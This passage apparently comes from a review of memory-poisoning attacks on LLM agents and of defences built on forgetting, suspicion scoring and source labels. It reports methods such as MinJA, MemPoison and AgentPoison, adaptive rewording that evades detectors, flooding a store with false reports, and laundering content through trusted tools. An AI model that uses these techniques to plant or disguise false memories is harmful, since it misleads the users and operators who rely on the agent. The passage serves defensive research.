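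This was a small experiment on now-outdated models. It used one pair of patients and one question, with 50 wordings of the attack. A rate of 6.67 percent would be 3.3 runs out of 50, so the number of runs must have been different, and the paper doesn't give it. The agent also searched by edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one text into another. This favours entries that repeat the question's wording, and a search by meaning might rank them differently. The researchers didn't test whether the two entries about the patient mattered more than the other four. Most importantly, they compared a filled store with an empty one and never let a decay rule delete anything, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection such a rule would remove.

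### When a large store doesn't help

The researchers expect that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. Later results make this doubtful, since the entry that Wang and colleagues planted with MemPoison nearly always ranked first even among 7,000 genuine ones. They also tested MINJA, the attack from the hospital study, on three agents that stored text as it arrived and already held 2,000 genuine entries. The table shows how often the planted entry ranked first, in percent:

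| Agent | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant | 45 | 100 |
| Medical | 6 | 94 |
| Financial | 36 | 92 |

Genuine entries often outranked MINJA's because the two kinds of text resemble each other. They rarely outranked MemPoison's, which were a much closer match.

A large memory store was not safe even against MINJA. With 8,000 genuine entries, the agent answered only about half of ordinary questions correctly when one entry was planted, and fewer than a fifth when four were. The agent kept retrieving the planted entries for ordinary questions because they looked so much like genuine ones.

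When Wang and colleagues planted five entries, the simpler attacks succeeded most often if the agent retrieved about five. Beyond that, the additional entries were genuine and attack success fell, whereas in the hospital study it rose. Retrieving more entries therefore helps the attacker if the planted ones rank low, but helps the agent if they rank high. MemPoison succeeded every time, however many entries the agent retrieved.

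An agent's protection therefore depends less on the size of its store than on whether it has genuine entries that match the same question about as well as the planted one. For a subject that seldom comes up, the agent may have few such entries and leave them unused, so decay would remove them early. The forgetting operation that Wang and colleagues tested lowered ordinary accuracy more than attack success, which is consistent with the loss of genuine entries but doesn't show that this loss was the cause.

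### A conclusion without its details

Forgetting can also remove part of a memory and leave the rest. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) tested what happens when a note keeps a wrong conclusion but loses the details needed to check it. In one type of problem, a model had to calculate the price of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which is $46. A false remark that the pens came to $27 led it to a total of $55, and later turns built on that figure. The test program then reduced the conversation to a short note and started a new session, in which a user told the model that the pens subtotal was wrong but didn't give the right one.

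When the note kept the quantities and prices but dropped the total, Llama-3.1-8B recovered the right answer 99 percent of the time and Grok 4.3 every time. When it kept the wrong total and dropped the quantities, neither model ever recovered the right answer. Padding the second note with neutral text until it was at least as long as the first made no difference, so length was not the cause.

No model can recalculate a total without the quantities, so that result is unsurprising. The more informative comparison is with a blank note, which also makes recovery impossible. The first two columns of figures show how often each model gave a wrong total when it was free to decline. For the last column, Kwon required a number as the answer and counted how often it was the old wrong total. All figures are percentages:

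| Model | Blank note: wrong answer | Note with wrong total: wrong answer | Note with wrong total, number required: old total repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 17 | 49 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 57 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

With a blank note, the models declined to answer. With the old, wrong total in the note, some gave a wrong answer instead, so for them the partial memory was worse than none. This was also true of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose wrong answers rose by 83 and 39 points. The OpenAI and Anthropic models avoided the error only when they could decline. When they had to give a value, as many software tools require for every field, they usually repeated the old total. With a blank note, forced answers never matched the old total, though they could still be wrong.

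The result doesn't hold everywhere. In a test with real dialogues about travel bookings, a note with a wrong time raised Opus's wrong answers from 0 to 49 percent, but Sonnet declined to answer with either note. In a customer-service test, weaker models often took a wrong action even with a blank note, so the faulty note was not clearly worse. Kwon introduced most of the errors, and when Llama made its own arithmetic mistakes and lost the details, it declined in all ten cases.

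Kwon studied summaries rather than decay by age, but a layered store can also keep a conclusion after the details behind it have faded. FinMem, for example, can keep a reflection for months after deleting the news item it was based on. A rule that keeps the entries that seem most important could do the same. In another of Kwon's tests, a model summarised conversations of about 25 turns in which a dull detail, such as a rate or an exemption, determined a dollar amount. As the summaries got shorter, a second model's success at correcting the amount fell from 46 percent to 0. When Kwon told the first model to keep whatever was needed for the calculation, success stayed between 56 and 82 percent.

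The details also protected models against false corrections. With the quantities in the note, Sonnet and Opus rejected a wrong total every time a user confidently asserted it. With only the old total, they mostly declined to answer and rarely accepted the user's figure (9 percent for Sonnet and 3 percent for Opus). For these two models, the details mainly let them give the right answer instead of none. Llama was easier to mislead. When a user kept insisting or supplied invented quantities, it gave the right answer at most 27 percent of the time, even with the real quantities in its note.

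Losing only some of the details creates a less visible problem. When the list of purchases was too long for the note, Opus added up the remaining items and presented the result as the full total in all 96 cases. Kwon then added a line showing how many of the original items the note contained, and Opus pointed out the gap or declined in 94 of 96 cases. Llama did so in only six. A store that deletes details could leave a similar line, at least for models that act on it.

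### How corrections and warnings fade in people

People can keep relying on a withdrawn claim right after its correction, and their belief in it also tends to recover over time. *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2017) reports experiments in which people rated how much they believed a mix of true and false statements. They then learned which were true, with either a brief or a detailed explanation, and rated them again immediately or after a delay. Over one week, their belief in the facts lasted better than their disbelief in the myths. Adults over 65 were worse at remembering to disbelieve the myths. Detailed explanations had a longer-lasting effect than brief ones.

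Swire and colleagues explain this with two memory processes. A claim feels familiar automatically, but remembering that it was false takes effort and becomes harder with time. Familiarity and the remembered explanation both favour belief in a true statement, but they conflict for a myth, so belief in the myth returns when people forget the correction. This account doesn't readily explain why the difference between facts and myths did not appear over three weeks.

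In two experiments reported in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025), 351 and 369 people rated news headlines, saw corrections, and rated the headlines again immediately and after either a week or a month. Corrections lowered belief in the false headlines at first, but part of this effect had disappeared by the final test. Belief stayed low when people still confidently recognised that a headline had been corrected. When they had recognised this at first but no longer did a month later, their belief was back at about its original level. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2023), a study of 612 people, found a similar link between forgetting corrections and returning to the original belief.

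These links don't prove that forgetting the correction caused the belief to return, because a headline with a memorable correction may also be easier to disbelieve for other reasons. An experiment that deliberately strengthens memory is better evidence. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) did this in five experiments with 11,759 people, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. They used "inoculation", which warns people about misinformation in advance and shows them how it misleads.

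In one experiment, people read a text that prepared them for a false claim about the scientific consensus on climate change. Compared with a control group, the text's protective effect was d = 0.74 immediately, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. Maertens and colleagues liken the decline to an exponential forgetting curve, but as with Ebbinghaus's data, no single stability fits all three values. The decline over the first 8 days implies a stability of about 12 days, and the decline over the next 21 days implies about 67. When people read the text again on day 8, the effect on day 29 was 0.48, but this was not a statistically significant improvement over a single reading.

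Another experiment used a short video about manipulative emotional language and compared several follow-up videos, shown about nine days later. The first video had an effect of 0.30 immediately. These were the effects after 29 days:

| Follow-up video | Effect after 29 days (d) |
|---|---|
| None about misinformation | 0.23 |
| Reminder of the threat only | 0.26 |
| The original video again | 0.25 |
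| Reminder of how to spot the technique | 0.44 |

Maertens and colleagues present this ranking as descriptive, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap. But the reminder about the technique also improved people's memory of the lesson, while the reminder of the threat improved neither memory nor motivation. Across the experiments, memory predicted people's resistance better than motivation did, so reminding people that misinformation is dangerous may do little.

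### Keeping a warning as long as the claim

An agent's memory should not let a correction fade before the claim it corrects. In FinMem, a news item that exposes a false figure in an annual report could fade before the report does.

Giving the correction a higher stability than the claim helps, but may not be enough. Suppose the claim has a stability of 30 days and the correction 60, and the store deletes entries when their retention falls below 5 percent. If the agent retrieves neither, the claim lasts 90 days and the correction 180. But if the agent retrieves only the claim, on days 80 and 160, and each retrieval restarts its decay, the claim lasts until day 250, 70 days longer than the correction. To prevent this, retrieving the claim would have to renew the correction too.

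Storing the false claim and its correction in one entry is simpler, because they then fade together and reach the prompt together. Experiments on people by Wahlheim and colleagues give this some support. Belief in false headlines stayed lowest when the correction showed both the false detail and the true one, although people also saw these corrections for twice as long. Repeating the false claim slightly hurts weaker models. When Kwon's notes kept the wrong total beside the quantities, Llama's success fell from 100 to 95 percent, while Sonnet and Opus still succeeded every time. The entry should also keep the reason for the correction, because corrections with detailed explanations worked for longer in people, and the models needed the quantities to recalculate.

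The agent may still need the warning after the false claim is deleted, because it may read the same claim again on another page. Such a warning can go unused for months and still matter, so a rule that favors frequently used memories would remove it early. The store could exempt the warning from decay or renew it on a schedule, like a booster. None of these studies tested such a rule on an agent under attack.

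Slower decay for corrections would also give attackers a new way to keep false information in memory. A planted entry disguised as a correction would decay just as slowly as a real one, and could outlast the true entry it supposedly corrects.

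## Can forgetting be aimed at suspect entries instead of old ones?

Exponential decay doesn't have to depend on age, which is weak evidence of whether somebody planted an entry. A program can estimate how suspicious each entry looks and fade the suspicious ones faster. *SMSR* (2026) criticises the hospital agent's defence for offering no proven limit on attacks. That defence used suspicion only to set each entry's starting trust score, and every score then fell with age. DREAM, which Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, instead uses suspicion to set how fast each entry decays.

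### How DREAM fades an entry

DREAM gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the entry's similarity to the question. An entry with a weight near zero stays in the store but rarely reaches the prompt.

Between tasks, the program checks the whole store in rounds. It adds random noise to a copy of each entry's embedding and scores how well the entry withstands it:

R = sim + p + e^(2(sim − 1))

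Here sim is the similarity between the noisy embedding and the original. The second term, p, ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher if the noisy embedding is much closer to the original than to the average of the whole store. The third term depends only on sim, so it adds no information, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a measure of coherent meaning.

The program flags an entry if its R is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average. Each flag raises the entry's suspicion score, which also runs from 0 to 1, by the distance between its R and the average. The suspicion score halves in every round that the entry passes. A separate usefulness score, again from 0 to 1, rises when the agent retrieves the entry and then completes its task. Together they set the decay rate:

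λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × suspicion) × (1 − usefulness)

new weight = weight × e^(−λ)

In the hospital tests, λ₀ was 0.4 and k was 10. If an entry passes the check and its usefulness is above 0.5, the program moves the entry's weight 60 percent of the way back to 1.

Suppose Lena's assistant holds two entries about her employer, one planted and one genuine. The planted entry has a suspicion of 0.5 and a usefulness of 0.1. Its λ is 0.4 × 6 × 0.9 = 2.16, so its weight falls from 1 to 0.12 after one round and 0.01 after two. The genuine entry has a usefulness of 0.8, and an earlier false alarm has left its weight at 0.7. It passes the check, so its weight rises to 0.88 after one round and 0.95 after two. After one round, the planted entry would score only 0.12 even for a question it matched perfectly, while the genuine entry would score 0.53 with a similarity of 0.6.

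Calendar time doesn't affect this fading, but an entry planted just after a round keeps its full weight until the next one. Read literally, the published rule fades every entry that doesn't qualify for restoration, including those that are neither suspicious nor useful. Liu and colleagues run ten rounds at a time, after which a genuine note that the agent has never used, with both scores at zero, would keep 2 percent of its weight. In their plots, genuine entries stay close to full weight, so their program must protect such notes somehow, perhaps by starting them with a high usefulness score.

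The threshold is also relative, so the program will nearly always flag some entries as suspect. If R follows a normal distribution, about 21 percent of entries fall below the threshold even when nobody has planted anything.

DREAM does not target outdated facts. When someone changes employer, for example, the old entry's embedding stays the same, and past use protects the entry from being forgotten, as it does in other memory stores that use reinforcement.

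### Results against two kinds of attack

Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on an agent that searches two databases of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-III, and on one that answers general-knowledge questions from a set called StrategyQA. Both agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the triggered attack, *AgentPoison* (2024), the planted entries take effect only when a request contains a particular phrase. In the other, MINJA, the attacker plants entries through ordinary queries. Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with several defences, including A-MemGuard, which has the model reason from different retrieved entries separately and discards those that lead to an unusual line of reasoning. The table shows attack success in percent:

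| Attack | Task | GPT: no defence | GPT: A-MemGuard | GPT: DREAM | Claude: no defence | Claude: A-MemGuard | Claude: DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | eICU | 100 | 65 | 2 | 63 | 12 | 4 |
| Triggered | MIMIC-III | 100 | 12 | 0 | 38 | 4 | 0 |
| Triggered | StrategyQA | 60 | 7 | 0 | 80 | 62 | 3 |
| Ordinary queries | eICU | 91 | 14 | 2 | 63 | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary queries | MIMIC-III | 63 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
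| Ordinary queries | StrategyQA | 91 | 69 | 12 | 46 | 0 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues report that DREAM cuts the success of triggered attacks by over 95 percent. That holds for five of the six combinations of task and model. In the sixth, Claude on eICU, the reduction is 94 percent.

DREAM's advantage is smaller against entries planted through ordinary queries. A-MemGuard matched it on MIMIC-III and beat it on StrategyQA with Claude. DREAM's weakest result was 12 percent, on StrategyQA with GPT-5.4-mini, where simply having a language model screen the retrieved text stopped every attack.

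DREAM took 178 seconds and about 46,000 tokens to answer ten queries, compared with about 380 seconds and 75,000 tokens for A-MemGuard. DREAM's checks are arithmetic on embeddings and need no calls to the language model. Most of them run between tasks, so the measured answering time may leave out some of their computation.

The agents also answered more ordinary questions correctly with DREAM than without it, but the size of this gain is uncertain. On StrategyQA with GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy was 45 percent when λ₀ was 0.1, 61 percent at 0.2 and 43 percent at 0.3. The main results use the best of these values, apparently chosen on the same questions. With a different embedding model, accuracy was 36.5 percent, and a small text classifier used as a defence reached 50.5 percent.

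### What decay contributes

Liu and colleagues didn't test decay with no diagnosis at all, but they did switch off parts of the system one at a time. These are the results for the triggered attack on eICU with GPT-5.4-mini, in percent:

| Version | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.1 | 85.0 |
| No noise in the check | 99.5 | 63.6 |
| No decay (λ₀ = 0) | 100 | 74.9 |
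| Suspicion doesn't speed up decay (k = 0) | 2.1 | 65.8 |
| No restoration of useful entries | 2.1 | 67.4 |

The version without noise comes closest to testing decay alone. Entries could still fade, but the attack succeeded almost every time, so decay did almost nothing without a working check. This test is imperfect because p can differ between entries even without noise. The check was equally ineffective without decay, because the program could flag an entry but not weaken it.

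Making suspicious entries fade faster, the feature that distinguishes DREAM's equation, had no effect on attack success. When k is zero, the check still decides which entries fade and which recover, and that seems to be enough. The extra speed mattered for accuracy, perhaps because it removes bad entries before repeated decay weakens the good ones.

Some other results are hard to reconcile with the formulas. On eICU, the attack succeeded at most 4 percent of the time with λ₀ between 0.1 and 0.6, about 99 percent of the time at 0.7 and 0.8, and at most 2 percent at 0.9 and 1.0. Stronger decay shouldn't make an attack succeed and then stop it again. Dropping the third term of R raised attack success to 77 percent, although that term only repeats what sim already measures. On StrategyQA, attack success was zero even with decay switched off. If all weights start at 1, nothing could have lowered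 them, so the agent should have been as vulnerable as the undefended one, where the attack succeeded 60 percent of the time.

One possible explanation is that each result depends on very few independent events. Liu and colleagues planted four entries, and the eICU percentages are consistent with a test of 187 questions. If the four entries drop out or survive together, nearly all 187 answers change at once, so random noise could move the result from 2 percent to 99.

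### Are planted entries more fragile?

DREAM relies on the assumption that noise disturbs planted entries more than genuine ones. When Liu and colleagues plotted the scores of both kinds, sim overlapped heavily, but p and the combined score R separated them well. DREAM also stopped most triggered attacks with a second embedding model, so the signal isn't specific to one model.

Fragility may be the wrong name for it, though. If every embedding has length 1 and contains d numbers, noise with standard deviation σ lowers the similarity to about

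sim ≈ 1/√(1 + dσ²)

This value is the same for every entry, whatever its text. For embeddings of 768 numbers, a common size, and the hospital setting of σ = 0.05, it is 0.59, and entries differ only by chance. If the embeddings differ in length, shorter ones will look more fragile, but a short embedding isn't evidence of an attack.

The remaining term, p, is low for entries close to the average of the store. With the same settings, an entry whose similarity to the average is 0.9 gets a p of about 0.76, and one with a similarity of 0.3 gets nearly 1. *AgentPoison* steers triggered requests to a "unique and compact region" of the embedding space, away from ordinary requests, so its entries should have a high p, but Liu and colleagues measured the opposite. Embedding length could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the formulas give no general reason to expect planted entries to fail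 the check.

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) instead rejects new entries that are unusually close to recent questions, because a planted entry has to be close to the victim's questions for the agent to retrieve it. Gowda proves that if a detector's score doesn't rise steadily with the retrieval score, some embeddings will rank higher in a search yet look less suspicious. DREAM's check ignores the questions, so it has this weakness in principle. But the proof assumes the attacker can choose any embedding, and an attacker who has to write actual text may not be able to produce the one they need.

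Even Gowda's detector failed 80 to 100 percent of the time against an attacker who knew its settings and reworded the entries, and the agent retrieved those entries as often as before. *MemMorph* (2026) describes planted records so similar to genuine ones that they leave "minimal distributional signal". The best of three defences, a language model that audited the memory, lowered that attack's success rate by 23.7 points, but the attack still succeeded on more than half of the tasks.

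Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the noise check could try to write entries that pass it. They didn't test this, and they consider it unlikely because most known attackers can only send queries or write a few entries. But their method is now public, and other detectors have done badly once attackers knew how they worked. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested SENTINEL, a detector for forged reasoning in an agent's memory, by giving a language model SENTINEL's list of warning signs and asking for entries that avoided them. On two GPT models from 2024, the attack succeeded at least 98 percent of the time, about as often as with no defence. *Hidden in Memory* found that defences that worked for some models broke down against adapted attacks.

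An attacker could also plant many entries. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard fails when consistent false entries flood the store and become the consensus. DREAM also assumes that planted entries are a small minority, but its threshold may tolerate more of them. If every planted entry had the same low score and every genuine entry had the same higher score, the rule would flag the planted ones until they made up about 61 percent of the store. Real scores vary, which would lower this limit. Liu and colleagues planted up to 64 entries in the hospital agent's memory, and DREAM still had the lowest attack success of the defences they compared.

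### Weak reminders in the brain

Liu and colleagues took the idea for DREAM from research on unwanted memories. In their account, a weak or indirect reminder makes a memory unstable, and it then fades unless something reinforces it, while a strong reminder strengthens it.

The studies they cite don't show that a weak reminder alone is enough to make a memory fade. In a 2022 experiment by Zhu, Anderson and Wang, people forgot unpleasant memories after reminders too faint to notice, but the reminders came while they were deliberately suppressing other memories. Two other cited studies also concern forgetting caused by suppression.

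The mechanisms also differ. In the brain, the reminder is thought to change the memory itself. DREAM adds noise to a copy of the entry and measures the effect, leaving the original unchanged. A separate formula then lowers the original's weight. The noise is only a test, and the program could apply the same decay after any other test.

These experiments also differ from DREAM in that the unwanted memories are unpleasant, not false, and the experimenters choose which ones to weaken. DREAM has to find the false entries first, and the research on suppression offers no method for that. The parallel may have been a useful source of ideas, but only the tests on agents can show whether DREAM works.

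### Suspecting the writer

An entry can also be suspect because of who wrote it. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the program's trust scores for agents as of March 2026, before it had a forgetting rule. Consistent writes raise the score, and contradictory writes, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity lower it. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete entries.

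Bhardwaj simulated agents that each started with a trust score of 0.667 and performed 200 operations. Well-behaved agents ended at about 0.945, and an agent that planted false entries ended at 0.048. In the hardest case, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began to plant contradictory entries, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. If every harmful operation had counted equally against the agent and none in its favour, its score would have dropped below 0.3 only after about 77 harmful operations.

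In the March version, trust didn't affect ranking, so the entries the agent had already written would have kept their place in searches. The trust-dependent decay in V3.3 partly fixes this. At a trust score of 0.249, entries fade 2.5 times as fast as those from a fully trusted agent. The program uses the current score when it applies decay, so the agent's older entries fade faster too, including those it wrote honestly. None of the six benchmarks Bhardwaj ran on V3.3 involved poisoning.

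*MemGuard* (2026) instead bases suspicion on task results. A checker judges how each past task went, and the system stores the verdict with the entry and later uses it to rank, merge or archive entries. MemGuard outperformed the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but the benchmarks measured task performance, not resistance to attacks.

### Deleting what is already labelled

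Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FSFM* that forgetting can save storage and computation, keep memories relevant, and remove harmful or private content. Their framework combines age-based decay, deliberate deletion, deletion triggered by safety rules, and reinforcement through use. They present it partly as a defence against memory poisoning.

Their experiment tested much less than this. They mixed 1,000 harmful texts from a public dataset with about 440,000 records from a customer-service assistant at China Mobile. The program scored each entry as follows:

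importance = 0.4 × quality + 0.3 × business value + 0.2 × recency and use + 0.1 × safety penalty

The safety penalty was −10 for dangerous texts and −2 for sensitive ones. When the store exceeded 70 percent of its full size, the program deleted the lowest-scoring entries. It removed all 1,000 dangerous texts.

The dangerous texts were labelled before the test began, so the result shows that a program can delete texts labelled as dangerous, but not that it can recognise a planted entry. Nobody attacked an agent or measured whether its answers changed. The 30 percent saving in storage follows directly from the size limit.

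The scoring could also fail on a planted entry that looks valuable. With these weights, the penalty lowers the total by only 1 point. A dangerous entry with top marks on everything else would score 1.5, while a harmless generic one would score at most 1.1, so the program would delete the harmless one first. Gu and colleagues also give a version of the formula that applies the penalty in full. That would avoid this problem, but only if the entry had already been identified as dangerous.

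The store also kept only 70.4 percent of records labelled important, compared with 99.99 percent of generic records, the reverse of what the framework is supposed to do. Gu and colleagues compared their method with deleting at random and deleting the oldest entries first, but that comparison included no measure of dangerous content.

In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a conceptual design in which entries fade with age to deal with outdated facts, and a separate check compares new information with established facts before it enters long-term memory. A planted claim that contradicts nothing already stored could still pass that check.

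## Does a record of where a memory came from protect better than its age?

Suppose Lena told her assistant that she works at Brandt, but a web page names a different firm. The ages of the two entries are weak evidence about which is right, but a memory store that recorded both sources can give Lena's statement more weight. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory called Nous that works this way and tests how well it withstands planted entries.

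### A store of probabilities

Nous keeps one list of Lena's possible employers, with a probability for each, and revises the list whenever a new report arrives. Each report has a reliability r between 0 and 1. If there are only two possible employers and the report names employer X, the new probability of X is

new p = r × p / (r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p))

Suppose the store assigns a probability of 90 percent to Brandt and 10 percent to another firm, and a report with a reliability of 0.8 names the other firm. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the denominator is 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the other firm's probability rises to 31 percent. A second such report raises it to 64 percent, which changes the store's answer from Brandt to the other firm. If the first report had a reliability of 0.2, it would have lowered the other firm's probability from 10 percent to 2.7 percent.

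Forgetting in Nous is a drift towards uncertainty. If no report arrives for a time t, each probability moves towards an equal share among the n possible values:

p after time t = λ^t × p + (1 − λ^t) / n

Suppose there are two possible employers and λ is 0.98 per day (an illustrative figure). A 99 percent belief in Brandt then falls to 56 percent after 100 days. Brandt is still the likelier employer, so the drift never corrects an outdated answer by itself. It does make a correction easier, because one report with a reliability of 0.8 is now enough to change the answer, and before the drift it would have taken four. It also makes it easier to plant a false answer. On a channel rated 0.6, an attacker would need one report after the 100 days instead of twelve. These are inferences from the formula. Singh ran Nous on the LoCoMo conversations, which never triggered its forgetting, so the tests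 provide no evidence about these effects.

The probabilities didn't help on LoCoMo either. On 385 questions, a model judge scored the full system at 69.6 percent and a version that kept the newest value at 72.5 percent. Singh attributes this to the conversations having few contradictions and the program giving every report the same reliability.

### Fifty false reports against four trusted ones

Singh then simulated an attacker who floods the store. Four trusted reports established a value, and the attacker added between 1 and 50 reports of a false one through a channel rated 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won, in percent, over 400 trials per cell:

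| How the store decides | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep the most frequent value | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight reports by how confident they sound | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cap reliability by channel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule sets a report's reliability to its channel's rating or the confidence of its wording, whichever is lower, so confident wording can't raise the reliability above the channel's rating.

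The cap works because reports rated 0.5 or lower cannot make a false value more likely. With two possible values, a report rated r multiplies the odds of its value by r/(1 − r). At 0.2 that factor is a quarter, so each false report makes the false value less likely, and 50 reports hurt the attacker more than one does. At 0.5 a report has no effect. Above 0.5 each report raises the odds a little, so enough of them can overturn any belief. Singh found that the defence held at any volume of reports up to a rating of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. The 400 trials add little evidence because the arithmetic largely determines the result, and every cell came out at 0 or 100 percent.

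The formula also suggests two weaknesses that Singh didn't test. First, with n possible values, a report counts in favour of its value whenever r is above 1/n, and an attacker could lower this threshold by naming more firms. If the store lists six possible employers, a report rated 0.2 multiplies the odds of the false firm against Brandt by 1.25, and 50 reports multiply them by about 70,000. Second, when there are only two possible values, each report on a distrusted channel counts against the value it gives, so an attacker could discredit the true value by repeating it there.

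### Why confident wording is a poor guide

Before adding the cap, Singh had a model estimate each report's reliability from its wording, so that "I think" lowered it and "confirmed" raised it. In 60 invented scenarios with contradictory statements, Nous found the current value every time when the true statements sounded more confident, compared with 67 percent for keeping the newest value and 90 percent for a model that read all the statements. Nous never found the current value when the false statements sounded confident and the true ones hesitant.

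An attacker can freely choose confident wording. Singh's estimator gave false reports an average reliability of 0.96 when they were written in an authoritative style and 0.25 when they were hesitant. Singh wrote both the reports and the estimator, so the result shows that a reliability signal based on wording can be forged, but it doesn't measure how often such forgeries would succeed against a deployed system.

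*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found the same weakness in models that decide whether to grant access to files. The prompt contained a false note that a user called Alice had administrator rights. When the note stated this flatly, all five models granted 81 percent of her requests. Adding that the claim came from a user lowered the rate to 47 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 but changed it little for the other four. When the note included the word "probably", the rates fell to between 0 and 40 percent.

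Memory software can remove that hesitation. Mem0 and another product, LangMem, turned every hedged claim in Kwon's poisoning test into a flat statement. The same problem arose with outdated facts, without any attacker. In one test, Alice had been an administrator but had lost the role in a session that never reached the memory store. The agent granted 69 percent of her requests with Mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem. Three of the models made no wrong grants when they could check an accurate staff directory.

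### False content that passes through a trusted tool

A label based on the channel is harder to forge, but an attacker can try to send the text through a more trusted one. When Singh passed the false reports through a tool the agent trusted, the reports inherited its high rating and the attack succeeded every time. The attack failed again once the reports carried the rating of their original source. Singh supplied the correct ratings in both cases and didn't build software to track them, so the 0 percent success rate applies to a store whose labels are always right.

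Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes two other ways the origin of a false claim can be lost. The agent may summarise the claim in a note, or several planted entries may appear to confirm each other. In Louck's design, a note gets the lowest trust level of any of its sources. An untrusted value can trigger a payment or another consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. Across eight models, no attack succeeded against this design, whereas up to 68 percent of attacks that disguised their origin succeeded against older defences. The design protects only actions, so a false claim can still affect an answer. It also depends on each channel being labelled correctly.

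In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) built software that records which retrieved memory entries influenced each new one. It stopped every attack in their three test workloads. The software scores the strength of each influence, and its guarantee no longer holds if any link in a chain of influences scores below a threshold.

Ordinary memory software often loses the source of a claim when it condenses a conversation. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user made it, and in the other it came from elsewhere, such as a tool or the assistant. They tried seven ways of writing memories with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the software stored some claims from elsewhere with more authority than their source justified, for example as facts about the user.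 The remaining combination stored no claims from elsewhere. On average, the software kept 26 percent of these claims and gave too much authority to about two-thirds of those it kept.

Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the message behind each memory, and the program stored a label based on who had sent that message. In their tests, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 percent without labels to none with them, while the share of legitimate tasks completed barely changed (39.7 percent without labels and 40.0 percent with them).

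### Can a model work out the source by itself?

Source labels would matter less if models could tell where a piece of text came from. People infer a memory's source from details that fade. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. The model either copied the second word of a pair or received only the first word and made up the second. It then had to say whether it had made up the second word.

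When the question came right after the word, the models recognised their own words every time. Accuracy on supplied words ranged from 48 to 100 percent, and most errors followed a failure to copy the word correctly.

In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. They now correctly identified the source of 66.4 percent of the supplied words but only 47.6 percent of their own, where guessing would give 50 percent. Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 76.3 and 38.5 percent, so the models attributed most of their own words to the user. An agent with this bias could mistake its own guess for something the user had told it. Most of the models could hardly tell supplied words from their own, though Llama 3.3, a 2024 model with 70 billion parameters, did much better.

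Feedback brought both figures to about 57 percent, but it also made the models copy words less accurately. Overall, the models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

The models failed these tests even though the whole conversation, including the answer, was still in the prompt. A stored note without a label would give them less information. But the tests used single words and only these six models, and newer commercial models may do better.

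### Ranking by source

A program that has source labels can use them to rank entries, much as a decaying store uses age. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, a memory system whose maker published the study. Its search score includes

0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust

where trust is 0.7 for the user's conversations and 0 for untrusted channels. An untrusted entry therefore ranks higher if its similarity exceeds that of a genuine one by more than 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi planted plain false statements that reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. They made up 1.2 percent of the store, and the share of correct answers to 120 questions fell from 85 to 30 percent. A filter that screened new entries for attacks let all 360 through, because nothing in their wording was suspicious. With the trust term switched on, accuracy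 was 32 percent, which is no real improvement.

Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the margin to 0.54, and accuracy recovered to 47.5 percent. But this setting excluded nearly everything from untrusted channels. When the store had no planted entries and the evidence for each answer came from an untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 86 to 4 percent. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved entries can come from untrusted channels, but hasn't tested this.

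*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success for ranking memories by source, though its store doesn't hold facts about a user. It describes a safety filter that decides what to refuse by using remembered attacks and harmless requests that resemble them. An attacker with direct access to the store added entries that made harmless requests look dangerous. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, the filter's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8 to 32.1 percent. When the filter multiplied the similarity score of every unvetted entry by 0.1, it never retrieved the planted entries, and refusals of harmless requests returned to 10.8 percent.

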